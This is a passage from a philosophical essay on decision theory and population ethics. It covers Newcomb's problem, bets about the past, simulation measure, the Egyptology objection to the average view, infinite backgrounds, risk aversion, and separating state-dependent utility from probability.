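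This reply works for many medical examples, but not for every version of Newcomb's problem. Stern points out in *The Chances of Choices* that a predictor might base her forecast both on your inclination and on whether you will follow it. Your choice would then give you further evidence about what is in the box, even if you already knew your inclination.

Stern also cites Jeffrey among the philosophers who doubt that the person in Newcomb's problem is making a genuine choice. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour had a similar idea, and suggested treating a decision as an intervention, a cause from outside the system that sets what the person does. In the smoking example, an intervention would make someone smoke regardless of any craving or lesion, so their smoking would be no evidence of either. Evidential decision theory would then give the same answers as causal decision theory.

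Stern finds two gaps in this proposal. The first is that a person's uncertainty can reasonably link two things in her beliefs even if they have no causal connection. The second appears when she has unusual evidence about the effects of her choice. Suppose an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be born underweight. Underweight babies do better if the cause is their mother's smoking than if it is a genetic condition. If she takes up smoking, that could explain the low weight, so she should think a genetic condition less likely. Her choice is then good news about the baby's genes, even though it is an intervention and has no effect on them.

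To close both gaps, Stern suggests that a choice is genuine only if each option has the same objective chance just before the person decides. He finds the idea attractive because it would solve both problems together, but he does not claim to have shown that it is true. The condition is demanding, since people usually come to a decision already inclined toward one option. If Stern's condition is right, people's genuine choices give them no evidence about things they cannot affect.

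In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Ahmed defends the theory, which he sums up as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do". He accepts its unusual recommendations, including that we should sometimes choose an option that indicates good news but does nothing to cause it. He thinks causal decision theory relies on a false picture in which some part of us intervenes in the world without being subject to it. In his view, our decisions are as open to outside influence as our digestion. It is hard to see why someone who agrees should ignore the evidence her own decision provides. But this view doesn't settle the question alone, because a causal theorist can agree that decisions have causes and still rate them only by their effects.

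### When the past settles the choice

Ahmed's best examples against causal decision theory are bets about the past. In one, you are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything you do. You can raise your arm or keep it down, and either option counts as a bet on whether yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws, guarantees that you will keep it down.

| Option | They guarantee that you keep it down | They do not |
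|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

If you raise your arm, the past can't have guaranteed that you would keep it down, so you lose $1. If you keep it down, the past did guarantee it, and you win $1. Keeping it down is clearly better. But you cannot affect the past, so the usual causal calculation uses the same probability *p* that the past guaranteed you would keep your arm down, whichever option you choose. Raising your arm is then worth 11*p* − 1 and keeping it down 11*p* − 10, so raising it comes out $9 better. This is because the calculation gives weight to two outcomes you are certain can't happen, gaining $10 by raising your arm and losing $10 by keeping it down.

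Kment thinks these bets show that causal theorists have misunderstood why causes matter. In his view, the point is to keep fixed the facts that the decision does not causally affect, including the laws of nature. He calls these the unaffected facts. We should evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with them. If they determine what you will do, only one option is compatible with them, and evaluating an option means assuming that it is the one. Kment shows that this produces a mixture of the two theories:

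value of an option = *d* × (its evidential value if the unaffected facts determine the choice) + (1 − *d*) × (its causal value if they do not)

Here *d* is your credence that the unaffected facts determine your choice, given that they allow the option you are evaluating. In Newcomb's problem, you should take one box if you are certain that those facts determine your choice and both if you are certain that they do not. If you are unsure, the answer depends on your credences.

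A small doubt that your choice is open can be enough to favour taking one box. Suppose you are 1 per cent confident that the unaffected facts determine your choice. If they do, you think they are equally likely to make you take one box or both, and that the predictor is 99 per cent reliable. Assuming that the facts allow a particular option rules out half of that 1 per cent, so *d* is 0.005/0.995, or about 0.005. The evidential part favours one box by *d* × 979,000, or about 4,920, and the causal part favours both by about 995, so one box is better by about 3,925. With the other assumptions unchanged, taking both boxes is better only if you are at least 99.8 per cent confident that the unaffected facts leave your choice open.

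This explains Ahmed's bets, but Kment has to restrict the principle that we should take an option that is better in every state, since taking both boxes is better whatever the opaque box contains. His rule may also require the smoker to give up a harmless pleasure because of what it indicates, if she is certain that the past determines whether she will smoke and her cravings don't already provide all the evidence that smoking would. Causal theorists will say that this is managing the news, and that believing in determinism doesn't make giving up smoking any better for her health.

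### Herrmann's test for control

These disputes assume that the person knows what she controls. Herrmann tries to infer this from her own probabilities and desires. His basic idea is that if someone sees a matter as under her control, its probability should follow its desirability. In his example, Hyperion, a titan in Greek myth, is deciding whether to fight the god Apollo. Hyperion wants to fight if Apollo comes alone but not if Apollo's sister Artemis joins in, and he may be able to ask a prophetess which it will be. If the decision is his, learning that Artemis will join should make him certain that he won't fight.

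For complete control over a set of alternatives, Herrmann requires that for each alternative there is something the person might learn, or in the default case nothing new at all, that meets two conditions:

1. Given that information, the alternative is more desirable than any of the others.
2. If she learns it, she becomes certain that the alternative will come true.

In addition, anything she could learn that meets the first condition for an alternative must also meet the second. Jeffrey had observed that some acts only shift the probabilities of several outcomes, as when someone tries to do something and may fail. For these acts, Herrmann replaces certainty with a weaker condition. Learning the information must make the best alternative more likely than the information alone would, and must not make any other alternative more likely. This allows for the kind of influence a manager has over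 a colleague's decision to promote someone.

In Newcomb's problem, whether someone passes the weaker test for control can depend on which decision theory she follows. Suppose a sponsor may offer $3,000,000 to any player whose opaque box is empty, and the predictor foresees whether the sponsor will make the offer and how the player will respond. Without the offer, someone who follows evidential decision theory takes one box and is 99 per cent confident that it contains the million. If she learns of the offer, she takes both boxes, because that is now the best news, and is 99 per cent confident that the opaque box is empty. Her probability for what is in the box follows what she would like to be in it, so she passes the test. Someone who follows causal decision theory takes both boxes with or without the offer. She thinks the opaque box is probably empty in either case, so she fails.

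The two people face the same box, and neither can causally affect what is in it. Herrmann presents his conditions as a sign that a person sees herself as having control, and leaves open whether meeting them is enough. The example suggests that meeting them is not enough for causal control. A defender of evidential decision theory could reply that the test is right and that a person who decides as she does has a kind of control over the box.

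If "probability" means credence, the third claim correctly describes what people can control. Whether the change in credence gives them a reason to choose differently depends on the theory of choice. It does under evidential decision theory, but not under causal decision theory unless the news is about what the act itself would achieve, as Gallow thinks. On Kment's account, the change matters to the extent that the person thinks the unaffected facts determine her choice.

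### Measure

The essay *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* describes a view on which some possible worlds are more real than others, and a world's probability is how real it is. People who hold this view sometimes call this quantity "measure" or "reality fluid". The essay notes that it seems arbitrary which worlds are more real. Some people think that running an exact computer simulation of a world would add to whatever measure it already has, because what happens in that world would then happen more often.

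Suppose a possible world has a value of −50, perhaps because its people live through a long famine, and a weight of 0.001. It contributes −50 × 0.001, or −0.05, to the total value of all worlds. If a researcher chose to simulate it exactly, its weight would double to 0.002 and its contribution would become −0.10, so the total would fall by 0.05. The simulation would not change anything that happens to the people in the famine.

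Suppose also that the simulation would teach the researcher something worth 0.03 to the total. She should not run it, because running it would also lower the total by 0.05. If the famine had been milder and the world's value only −20, running it would have lowered the total by only 0.02, and she should have gone ahead. If weights work this way, the third claim is true, and the value of a world she can't alter can determine what she ought to do. She has only partial control over the weight, since she can raise it above 0.001 but can't lower it.

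The example assumes that a second run of the same experiences counts as much as the first. *Probabilities are not the right concept* (Matolcsi, 2026) uses a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty to show how much can depend on this assumption. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, giving her a drug in between that makes her forget the first time. Each time she wakes, she can choose either a chocolate if the coin landed heads or a chocolate with probability *p*, decided by a random number generator.

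If two identical chocolates are twice as good as one, choosing heads is worth 1/2 and choosing the generator is worth *p*/2 + 2*p*/2, so she is indifferent when *p* is 1/3. Suppose instead that eating the same chocolate twice, and forgetting it, is no better than eating it once. Then it only matters whether she eats a chocolate at all, and the generator gives her at least one with probability *p*/2 + (1 − (1 − *p*)²)/2, which equals 1/2 when *p* is about 0.382. The two calculations differ only in the value of repetition. Someone who thinks repeated experiences add nothing could likewise say that the researcher's simulation adds nothing to the −0.05.

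People who count repetitions can give simulations enormous weight. Matolcsi considers the chance that a spacefaring civilisation simulates minds that believe they are living in the millennium when their species either spreads to other planets or dies out. He reckons that the simulated minds would vastly outweigh the real ones even if there were only a one-in-a-billion chance that a civilisation devotes a billionth of its resources to simulating them.

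Others hold that a simulation makes no difference to the world it depicts. A calculator does not make it any more true that 2 + 2 = 4. On this view, a computer that works out what happens in a possible world only shows its operators what was already true of that world. The weight would stay at 0.001 however many times the researcher ran the program, and the third claim would be false.

The fall of 0.05 also depends on letting the total weight of all worlds grow. If the weights must always add up to 1, raising one world's share lowers the others', so the result depends on how that world compares with the rest. If the other worlds have an average value of −60, the weighted total before the simulation is −59.99. Doubling the weight of the −50 world and rescaling all the weights to add up to 1 raises the total to about −59.98. Simulating the famine would then make things slightly better overall,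 because the world with the famine, though bad, is less bad than the average of the others.

The researcher's choice has a simpler description. The computer is in her own world, so if the simulated people can suffer, running the program adds suffering there. She would be changing a fact she can control, the number of people suffering in her world, and the weight of the other world need not change. On this description, the example doesn't support the third claim. The loss from running the simulation could also be much larger, 25 instead of 0.05, if her own world has a weight of 0.5 and the new suffering counts there at its full value of −50. Whichever description she uses, she should count the suffering only once.

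## Testing whether an unchangeable fact affects the choice

John's miserable week lowered the expected utility of every drug by the same 50, so it didn't affect Jill's choice. This result depended on two features of her problem, and many decisions lack one of them.

### Why a fixed background cancels

Suppose the value of taking option *a* in state *s* is *f*(*a*, *s*) + *B*(*s*). The first term is the worth of what the option changes. The second is the worth of the background, meaning everything in that state that stays the same whatever the person does, so it is constant across options within a state. Let *P*(*s* given *a*) be the probability of state *s* if the person takes option *a*.

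1. The expected utility of *a* is the sum, over all states, of *P*(*s* given *a*) × [*f*(*a*, *s*) + *B*(*s*)].
2. This splits into two sums, one of *P*(*s* given *a*) × *f*(*a*, *s*) and one of *P*(*s* given *a*) × *B*(*s*).
3. If each state has the same probability under every option, the second sum is the same number for every option. It disappears when we subtract one option's expected utility from another's.

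The first condition is separable value, which means that the total value is the sum of the values of the parts, and the value of each part does not depend on the others. The second is independence, which means that the background has the same probability under every option.

The constant term can differ between states and still cancel. Suppose John had his miserable week only if he has the form of the complaint that drug B cures. The term is then −50 in one state and 0 in the other, which lowers the expected value of each drug by 25, so A falls from 90 to 65 and B and C fall from 0 to −25. Jill does not need to know how bad the week was, but she would very much want to know whether it happened, because that would tell her which drug is the cure. The first claim is wrong because it treats a fact's value and its probability alike, when the value can cancel even though the probability is crucial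 to the choice.

If independence fails, the comparison between *a* and another option *a′* includes a background term, which is the sum, over all states, of [*P*(*s* given *a*) − *P*(*s* given *a′*)] × *B*(*s*). Suppose that choosing *a* rather than *a′* raises the probability that a distant civilisation is flourishing from 0.50 to 0.51, and that flourishing is worth 1,000 more than failure. The term is then 10, which outweighs any smaller local advantage of *a′*. Under evidential decision theory, the term counts even if the choice is only evidence about the civilisation and does not influence it. Only the difference in value between flourishing and failure matters. Adding a million to both values would not change the term, because the changes in probability add up to zero.

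### The average view and the Egyptians

Separability fails on the average view, which measures a population's value by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Welfare here is a number for how well a whole life goes. Suppose a couple could have a child whose life would have a welfare of 5, and the only other people are 100 strangers whom nobody can reach.

| Average welfare of the 100 strangers | Average after adding the child | Effect of adding the child |
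|---|---|---|
| 6 | About 5.99 | Worse |
| 4 | About 4.01 | Better |

If the strangers' average welfare is *m*, having the child changes the overall average by (5 − *m*)/101. The couple's choice has no effect on the strangers, so independence holds, but the strangers' welfare still determines whether having the child makes things better. If the couple think the strangers average either 6 or 4, the probabilities matter too, because having the child raises the expected average only if 4 is more likely.

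Jeff McMahan raised this objection to the average view in 1981, and Derek Parfit gave the best-known version in 1984, replacing the strangers with the ancient Egyptians. If the average view were correct, the couple would have a reason to study Egyptology before having a child, because the better the Egyptians' lives were, the more likely a new life would be to lower the average. Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection, and many think it refutes the average view.

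The objection can't rest only on the fact that no one can change how the Egyptians lived. Jill can't change the chemistry of drug B either, and it is obviously relevant to her choice. But the chemistry affects what happens to John, while the Egyptians' welfare has no bearing on how well the child's life, or anyone else's, will go. Someone who believes that what matters is how well people live on the whole may reply that the Egyptians count because they are some of the people. This reply is consistent, but it requires the couple to treat Egyptology as relevant to whether they should have children.

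In *The Sum of Averages*, Grill (2023) averages the welfare of people born at about the same time, then adds up the averages for all the generations. The Egyptians belong to other generations, so they no longer affect whether the child's life is an improvement. But *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (2023) argues that Grill avoids only the most literal version of the objection, because the value of a new life still depends on other lives that seem irrelevant. If the 100 strangers were born in a distant galaxy in the same year as the child, their welfare would still affect whether the child's life is an improvement.

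The paper also objects that Grill's view can rank an outcome as better when every individual is worse off. Suppose one generation consists of Ana, with a welfare of 10, and Ben, with 2, and the next consists only of Cy, with 2. The averages are 6 and 2, for a total of 8. If Ben had been born a generation later and all three had lost one unit, the averages would have been 9 and 1, for a total of 10.

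Full separability is the simplest way to avoid every objection of this kind, but some failures of separability seem harmless. An egalitarian might care about inequality only between people in the same society. The value of a new life would then depend on how others in that society live, which is much easier to accept than its depending on how the ancient Egyptians lived.

### Counting only what lies in the future

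Another way to exclude the Egyptians is to average only over people a present choice could affect, such as those in our future light cone. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, think this gives up the attractive idea that the reason to do something is that it makes the world better. It is hard to explain why someone should improve the average in their own light cone if that makes the world as a whole worse.

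They also show that two people who follow this rule can get in each other's way, even with the same values and perfect information. The first chooses between creating a life with a welfare of 0, which will end before the second person decides, and a life with a welfare of −1, which will begin when the second person decides. The second then chooses between creating three lives with a welfare of 5 each and one with a welfare of 6. Each person counts only lives that are still to come when they decide.

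| Lives created | Average for the first person | Average for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| 0, then one life at 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 0, then three lives at 5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| −1, with three lives at 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| −1, with one life at 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the first person creates the life at 0, the second will ignore it and create the single life at 6. The first person prefers an average of 3.5 to 3, so creates the life at −1, and the second then creates the three lives at 5. Both would have preferred the life at 0 followed by the three lives at 5. If value were separable, this conflict would not arise, because the life at 0 would not affect the second person's comparison, whether or not it was in the past.

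The restriction would also leave a large background population. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that the next century will include 10¹² wild mammals, and most human choices will hardly change how many of them live at each level of welfare.

### Very large backgrounds

Tarsney and Thomas prove that the average view comes to agree with a separable one as the background grows, so even an enormous background need not make the average view unworkable in practice.

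If *k* new people with an average welfare of *w* join *n* existing people with an average of *c*, the overall average changes by *k*(*w* − *c*)/(*n* + *k*). When *n* is huge, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the options rank in order of *k*(*w* − *c*). This is critical-level utilitarianism, which adds up the amounts by which lives exceed or fall short of a fixed level, here the existing people's average welfare *c*.

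The background does not have to be very large to reverse a decision. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, 10 billion people have a welfare of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create some number of new people at 1.5. If no one else exists, the average view favours raising the existing people, however many new people we could create. Suppose we could create 100 billion. The averages are then 2 for raising the existing people and about 1.45 for creating new ones. If there are also 10 billion people at 0 whom we cannot affect, the averages become 1 and about 1.33, so creating new people is better. By Tarsney and Thomas's formula, creating new people becomes better once this background exceeds about 4.3 billion.

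The real background population is far larger. About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, based on 10¹¹ wild mammals alive at any time, a tenth of them dying each year, over 66 million years. Including all vertebrates over 500 million years gives at least 5 × 10²⁰. Weighting the mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, so that a mouse counts for less than a person, reduces the mammal total to about 10¹³, still a thousand times the number of people alive today.

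These figures can greatly affect how much the present generation should sacrifice to prevent an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, that would drastically reduce the future population. Tarsney and Thomas consider 10¹⁰ people living now, with an average welfare of 1, and 10¹⁷ future people, with an average welfare of 2, who will exist only if there is no catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is 0.5, and the background has an average welfare of 0. Their results imply the following sacrifices to lower that probability by one in a billion.

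| Background population | Worthwhile loss in the present generation's average welfare |
|---|---|
| None | 0.000000002 |
| 10¹³ | 0.000004 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.02 |

Critical-level utilitarianism gives the last figure whatever the size of the background population. But on the average view, the worthwhile sacrifice is 5,000 times larger with a low estimate for all vertebrates than with the neuron-weighted mammals. Anyone who holds that view would have to decide whether prehistoric fish count before deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction.

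The limit result only partly restores cancellation. Once the background is large enough, its exact size stops affecting the choice, but its average welfare still matters because it serves as the critical level. The couple deciding whether to have a child with welfare 5 still need to know whether that average is 4 or 6. If the background consists mainly of small animals that die young, Tarsney and Thomas think the average is probably close to zero and may be negative. If it consists mainly of advanced alien civilisations, the average could be almost anything.

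Several other non-separable theories behave similarly, but a growing background produces stranger results in one of them, geometric rank-discounting. This theory lists people from worst off to best off and gives each a smaller weight than the one before. Suppose each weight is 0.9 times the previous one, and we must create either two people with a welfare of 99 or one at 98 and another at 1,000. If no one else exists, the second pair is much better. If there are also at least 86 people at 100 whom we cannot affect, the first pair is better, because those people come before the person at 1,000 in the list and so make that person's weight tiny. As the background grows, this theory approaches one that gives absolute priority to the worse off.

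### Aversion to risk

Separability can also fail because of a person's attitude to risk. Suppose a risk-averse person ranks options by the expected square root of the total good in the world. She can either produce 3 units of good for certain or take a gamble with a 50% chance of producing 10 units and a 50% chance of producing none.

| Good already in the world | Value of the sure 3 | Value of the even chance of 10 | Better option |
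|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | √3 ≈ 1.73 | ½√10 + ½√0 ≈ 1.58 | Sure 3 |
| 100 | √103 ≈ 10.15 | ½√110 + ½√100 ≈ 10.24 | Even chance of 10 |

The square root curve is steep near zero and almost straight between 100 and 110, so in the second case she is nearly indifferent to risk. The two options are equal when the background is worth exactly 0.125, and the gamble is better if it is worth more. If she is confident that the rest of the world contains much more good than that, she doesn't need a precise estimate of its value.

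Under some forms of risk aversion, a known background does not affect the choice. If utility is 1 − e^(−*x*/5), where *x* is the total good, the sure 3 scores about 0.451 and the gamble 0.432. Adding a background of 100 multiplies every difference in utility by the same positive number, so the gap shrinks but the sure 3 still scores higher. The drawback is that she would rather save four lives for certain than take an even chance of saving a billion, because a sure 4 scores 0.551 and an even chance of any amount of good scores less than 0.5.

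Fanaticism is the view that a tiny probability of a sufficiently large good is better than a guarantee of a modest one. Most people find it hard to accept, but *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that avoiding it has several drawbacks. One is that rankings would depend on the background, including remote events that nobody can affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. The exponential example shows that this argument needs more than a known background, since the utility in that example never exceeds 1 and so is not fanatical about large goods. Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Zachary Goodsell have raised objections to this line of argument, and Wilkinson defends its premises against them in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Someone who finds fanaticism less believable than a little dependence on Egypt can accept the reasoning and reject fanaticism.

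### Valuing only the difference one makes

A risk-averse person might try to exclude whatever exists anyway by caring only about the difference she makes compared with doing nothing. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues argue in *On the desire to make a difference* (2022) that this can conflict with wanting the world to be better.

In one example, Jon hears about a landslide in a nearby town. If the disaster is severe, he can save six people and 14 will still die. If it is mild, he can save two and one will die. Jon hopes it is severe because he would save more people. He can't influence how severe it is, and he should help in either case, so his preference doesn't lead him to do anything wrong. But it is a strange attitude to a fact he can't control. A patient would not prefer a disease that shortens his life by 14 years even with treatment to one that shortens it by one year, just because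 treatment would save more years.

Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Suppose a coin toss will determine how much good there is, and Jon can take option A, take option B, or do nothing.

| Option | Total good on heads | Total good on tails | Difference on heads | Difference on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

A gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20, and B gives it an even chance of 10 or 25. B is clearly better for the world. But if Jon ranks options by the expected square root of the difference he makes, A scores about 3.16 and B scores 2.5. He would keep choosing A until B's higher outcome rose from 25 to 40.

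The square root rule can produce even worse results when a group follows it. Two donors, Rio and Renzo, each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing half a life. The risky project has an equal chance of saving four lives or none, and if both donors choose it, exactly one of them will succeed. Under the rule, the safe project scores about 1.22 and the risky one scores 1, so both donors choose the safe project and together save the equivalent of three lives. If both had chosen the risky project, they would certainly have saved four.

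Greaves and colleagues conclude that such preferences can't be purely benevolent, though people might have them because they want their own lives to be more meaningful. The problem arises when someone cares about the difference she makes and is also averse to risk. If she instead maximises the expected difference, she will choose the same options as someone who maximises the expected total, because subtracting the same background value from every option doesn't change their ranking.

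### Infinite backgrounds

The derivation assumed that the background has a finite expected value. If that value is infinite, subtracting it from both sides gives infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. *Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom 2011) points out that modern cosmology suggests the universe probably contains infinitely many happy and unhappy people. Adding a finite amount of good to an infinite total leaves it the same size, and a total that includes both infinite good and infinite bad has no defined value. If we ought to maximise total value, causing a famine and preventing one seem equally acceptable. Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis. Any positive probability that the world is infinite is enough to make the expected total infinite or undefined.

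The natural remedy is to compare the options before adding anything up. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022) describe a principle that takes the difference in value at each location, which may be a person or a place, and then adds up the differences. Nearly all proposals for ranking infinite worlds imply this principle.

| | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 | Every later location |
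|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option *a* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Option *b* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both totals are infinite, but the differences add up to 1, so option *a* is better. Unlike Jon's rule, this method compares the options with each other rather than with doing nothing, and it does not take the square root of the differences.

When outcomes are uncertain, Tarsney and Wilkinson multiply each possible value at each location by the difference in its probability between the two options, and add up the results. A location adds nothing to the total if its probabilities are the same under both options, even if the choice will change what happens there. For example, some versions of the standard cosmological model imply that random fluctuations will keep producing conscious brains forever after the heat death of the universe. A choice made today might alter which brains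 appear, but no one has any evidence about how, so the probabilities are the same under both options and the brains don't affect the total.

Bostrom finds two difficulties with a related proposal, to evaluate only the changes a person causes. First, people would have to do good even when it does not increase the world's total value. Second, they should give some probability to current physics being wrong in a way that would let them affect infinitely many people, and then the expected value of their effects may be undefined again.

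Tarsney and Wilkinson's method has a similar limit. Suppose a possible future population contains infinitely many lives of value 1 and infinitely many of value −1, and a choice raises the probability of that population from 0.50 to 0.51. The choice changes the expected value of each life by 0.01 or −0.01. Adding these differences in pairs gives zero, but taking two positive terms for every negative one gives a sum that grows without limit. The method gives no reason to prefer one order. Real choices might have this structure, because our distant descendants might find a way to create infinitely many minds, and anything that affects humanity's survival could change the probability of that. If evidential decision theory is right, a choice could also be evidence about what infinitely many similar people elsewhere are doing.

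We could order the locations by their position in space when adding them up, but then position would affect value. Bostrom imagines a hotel with infinitely many rooms where two of every three guests are happy. The guests could swap rooms so that only every third room has a happy occupant. Under a rule based on position, this would be a change for the worse, although no guest is worse off.

### The test

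The following procedure tests whether an uncontrollable fact affects a particular decision. A fact that drops out may still have been good or bad.

1. Write down the value of each option in each state, including the background. Use the theory of value and the attitude to risk that you actually hold.
2. Check whether the probability of any background state differs between options, according to your theory of choice. If it does, keep the surviving term in the comparison.
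3. Change the value of the fact across the whole range you find credible, and work out the ranking each time. If the ranking never changes, you can leave that value out of this decision.
4. If the ranking does change, find the point at which it changes, such as an average welfare of 5 for the couple or a background of 0.125 for the gamble. If your credible range lies on both sides of that point, weigh the possibilities by their probability, and investigate further if better evidence is worth the cost.
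5. Repeat the third step with the fact's probability, which may matter even if the value cancels.
6. If the totals are infinite or undefined, replace them with the differences in value or probability at each location. If the sum of those differences depends on the order in which you add them, this test cannot rank the options.

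## Separating how likely a fact is from how much it matters

The test for whether a fact affects a choice works only if people know their own probabilities and values. An observer who sees only their choices has less information. On one reading of the first claim, the value of an uncontrollable fact is meaningless because nobody could infer it from a person's choices. Economists have studied a closely related problem since the 1950s, mostly to learn what people believe from how they bet.

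### What bets leave open

Suppose Ruth thinks two states are equally likely, but a dollar is worth three times as much to her in the second. Economists call this state-dependent utility. Leo thinks the second state is three times as likely as the first, and a dollar is worth the same to him in both.

| | Probabilities | Scale factors | Probability × scale factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 3 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
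| Leo | 0.25 and 0.75 | 2 and 2 | 0.5 and 1.5 |

Both are indifferent between $3 in the first state and $1 in the second, and they accept and refuse the same bets. As with the biased coin, their bets reveal only the products.

The general version is as follows. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability of state *s*, and let *u*(*x*, *s*) be the value of outcome *x* in that state. Choose any other probabilities *q*(*s*), provided that none of the *p*(*s*) or *q*(*s*) is zero, and any numbers *k*(*s*). Then replace the old values with

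*u′*(*x*, *s*) = [*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)] × *u*(*x*, *s*) + *k*(*s*)

With *q* and *u′*, each bet's expected utility is its old expected utility plus the sum of *q*(*s*) × *k*(*s*). That sum is the same for every bet, so the ranking doesn't change. Someone's bets therefore show how they rank the outcomes within a state, and how a gain in one state compares with a gain in another after each has been multiplied by its probability. Bets don't show the probabilities, the scale factors or the constant terms, and the constant terms are what most people would mean by the value of an uncontrollable fact.

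Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed by a disease. He may recover within a year, and she would enjoy money more if he did. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 10 per cent chance of staying paralysed. If a dollar is worth six times as much to her if he recovers, she must think the chance is 40 per cent.

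Savage's theory gives a unique answer in such cases only by assuming that the value of money doesn't depend on the state of the world. The economist Robert Aumann raised the problem in letters to Savage, who agreed that it was serious but replied, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along."

The assumption can be arbitrary even when money is all that matters. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) adapts an example about currencies from Mark Schervish and colleagues. Suppose a euro will be worth either $1 or $2 next year, and a trader is indifferent between a bet that pays $100 in the first case and a bet that pays $100 in the second. An observer who counts in dollars infers that the two cases are equally likely. An observer who counts in euros sees the trader treat €100 in the first case as equal to €50 in the second, and infers that the second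 case has a probability of 2/3.

Aumann's example was Mr. Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, supposes that Smith is a surgeon, so his opinion of her chances is worth having, and considers four ways he might react to her death. Suppose Smith thinks she has an even chance of surviving, and that *x* dollars are worth *x* to him if she lives.

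| If she died, he would | Value of *x* dollars after her death | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Become more cautious | √*x* | Odds that vary with the size of the prize |
| Give up worldly things | −*x* | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| Not care about anything | The same for every *x* | Her death has a probability of 0 |
| Enjoy everything half as much | *x*/2 | Her survival has a probability of 2/3 |

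In the first two cases, his bets violate Savage's axioms, so the observer can tell that something is wrong. For example, suppose the cautious husband must choose between two bets. The first pays a prize if his wife dies, and the second pays the same prize if she lives and he also wins a one-in-five draw. If the prize is $100, the bets are worth 5 and 10 to him, so he prefers the second. If it is $9, they are worth 1.5 and 0.9, so he prefers the first. In the last two cases, his bets satisfy every axiom, and the observer confidently draws the wrong conclusion.

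The example of the husband who would not care about anything is especially relevant to facts no one can influence. Someone who ignores a state in all her choices may think it is impossible, or she may think it is quite likely but believe that nothing she could gain or lose in it matters. Savage's theorem assigns the state zero probability in either case.

### How influence can break the tie

The essay *Utility vs Probability* proposes using the product problem to make an AI system act as if some event were more likely, without giving it a false belief. If the system cannot affect the event, doubling the event's odds has the same effect on the system's choices as doubling the value of every outcome in which it occurs.

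This stops working if the system can change the event's probability. Suppose its situation is worth 10 if the event occurs and 12 if it doesn't. Doubling the first number gives 20, so the system will try to bring the event about. Subtracting 10 from both values beforehand makes no difference to an ordinary expected-utility calculation, but here it reverses the result. The values become 0 and 2, and doubling the 0 changes nothing, so the system will try to prevent the event. An agent that can influence an event has to compare the state where it occurs with the state where it doesn't, so its choices can reveal things that its bets on an event it can't influence do not.

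Drèze developed this idea in his 1958 doctoral thesis and a 1961 article. *Espérance morale avec risque moral* (Drèze 1987) gives the example of an archer in an Olympic contest. He is indifferent between receiving $100 if he wins, if he loses, or if a coin lands heads. He might not be indifferent if the prize were $100,000, because he could guarantee himself the prize for losing by aiming to miss. Economists call it moral hazard when someone can influence the event on which a payment depends.

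An observer can detect this without watching him shoot. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the prize goes with winning or with losing. If the archer insists that the toss take place before the contest, he presumably plans to aim accordingly. If he insists only when the prize is above $80,000, because only then would he aim to miss, then winning with no prize is worth as much to him as losing with $80,000. His behaviour shows how he compares winning and losing as whole states, including their constant terms.

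In a 2018 paper, Drèze illustrates the method with a sailor who plans to cross from Bermuda to the Azores. There are three possible states: no storm, a storm that does minor damage, and a storm that brings down the mast. He can sail alone or take a volunteer crew, who would make losing the mast less likely. Suppose taking them has a drawback of 3 units of value but cuts the probability of losing the mast from 0.2 to 0.1. If he takes them, he must think that losing the mast is more than 30 units worse than minor damage, because 0.1 × 30 is 3.

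That calculation requires knowing his probabilities, but Drèze's method can work without them. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the sailor goes alone or with the crew. We offer him $300 if the storm does minor damage and $100 if he loses the mast, and ask whether he would rather have the offer apply when he sails alone or with the crew. If he has no preference, the offer is worth the same to him either way. The crew only move probability from one kind of damage to the other, so $300 after minor damage must be worth as much to him as $100 after losing the mast. If value is proportional to money within each state, a dollar is worth three times as much to him after losing the mast.

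We can then infer his probabilities from his bets. Suppose that, when sailing alone, he values $200 paid after minor damage as much as $100 paid if he loses the mast. Since a dollar counts three times as much if he loses the mast, he must think losing it is two-thirds as likely as minor damage. Probabilities of 0.3 for minor damage and 0.2 for losing the mast would fit. Without knowing how much a dollar counts in each case, we might have inferred that he thinks losing the mast is twice as likely as minor damage.

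The general theorem works in much the same way:

1. Find two bets such that replacing one with the other is worth the same to the person whatever action she takes.
2. Let *D*(*s*) be the gain from the replacement in state *s*. For every action, the sum of the probability of each state times *D*(*s*) is then the same number.
3. One solution is for *D*(*s*) to be the same in every state, because probabilities always add up to 1.
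4. If the actions produce as many linearly independent lists of probabilities as there are states, this is the only solution. Lists are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted combination of the others.
5. Equal gains in every state give the scale factors. Dividing the products by the scale factors gives the probabilities.

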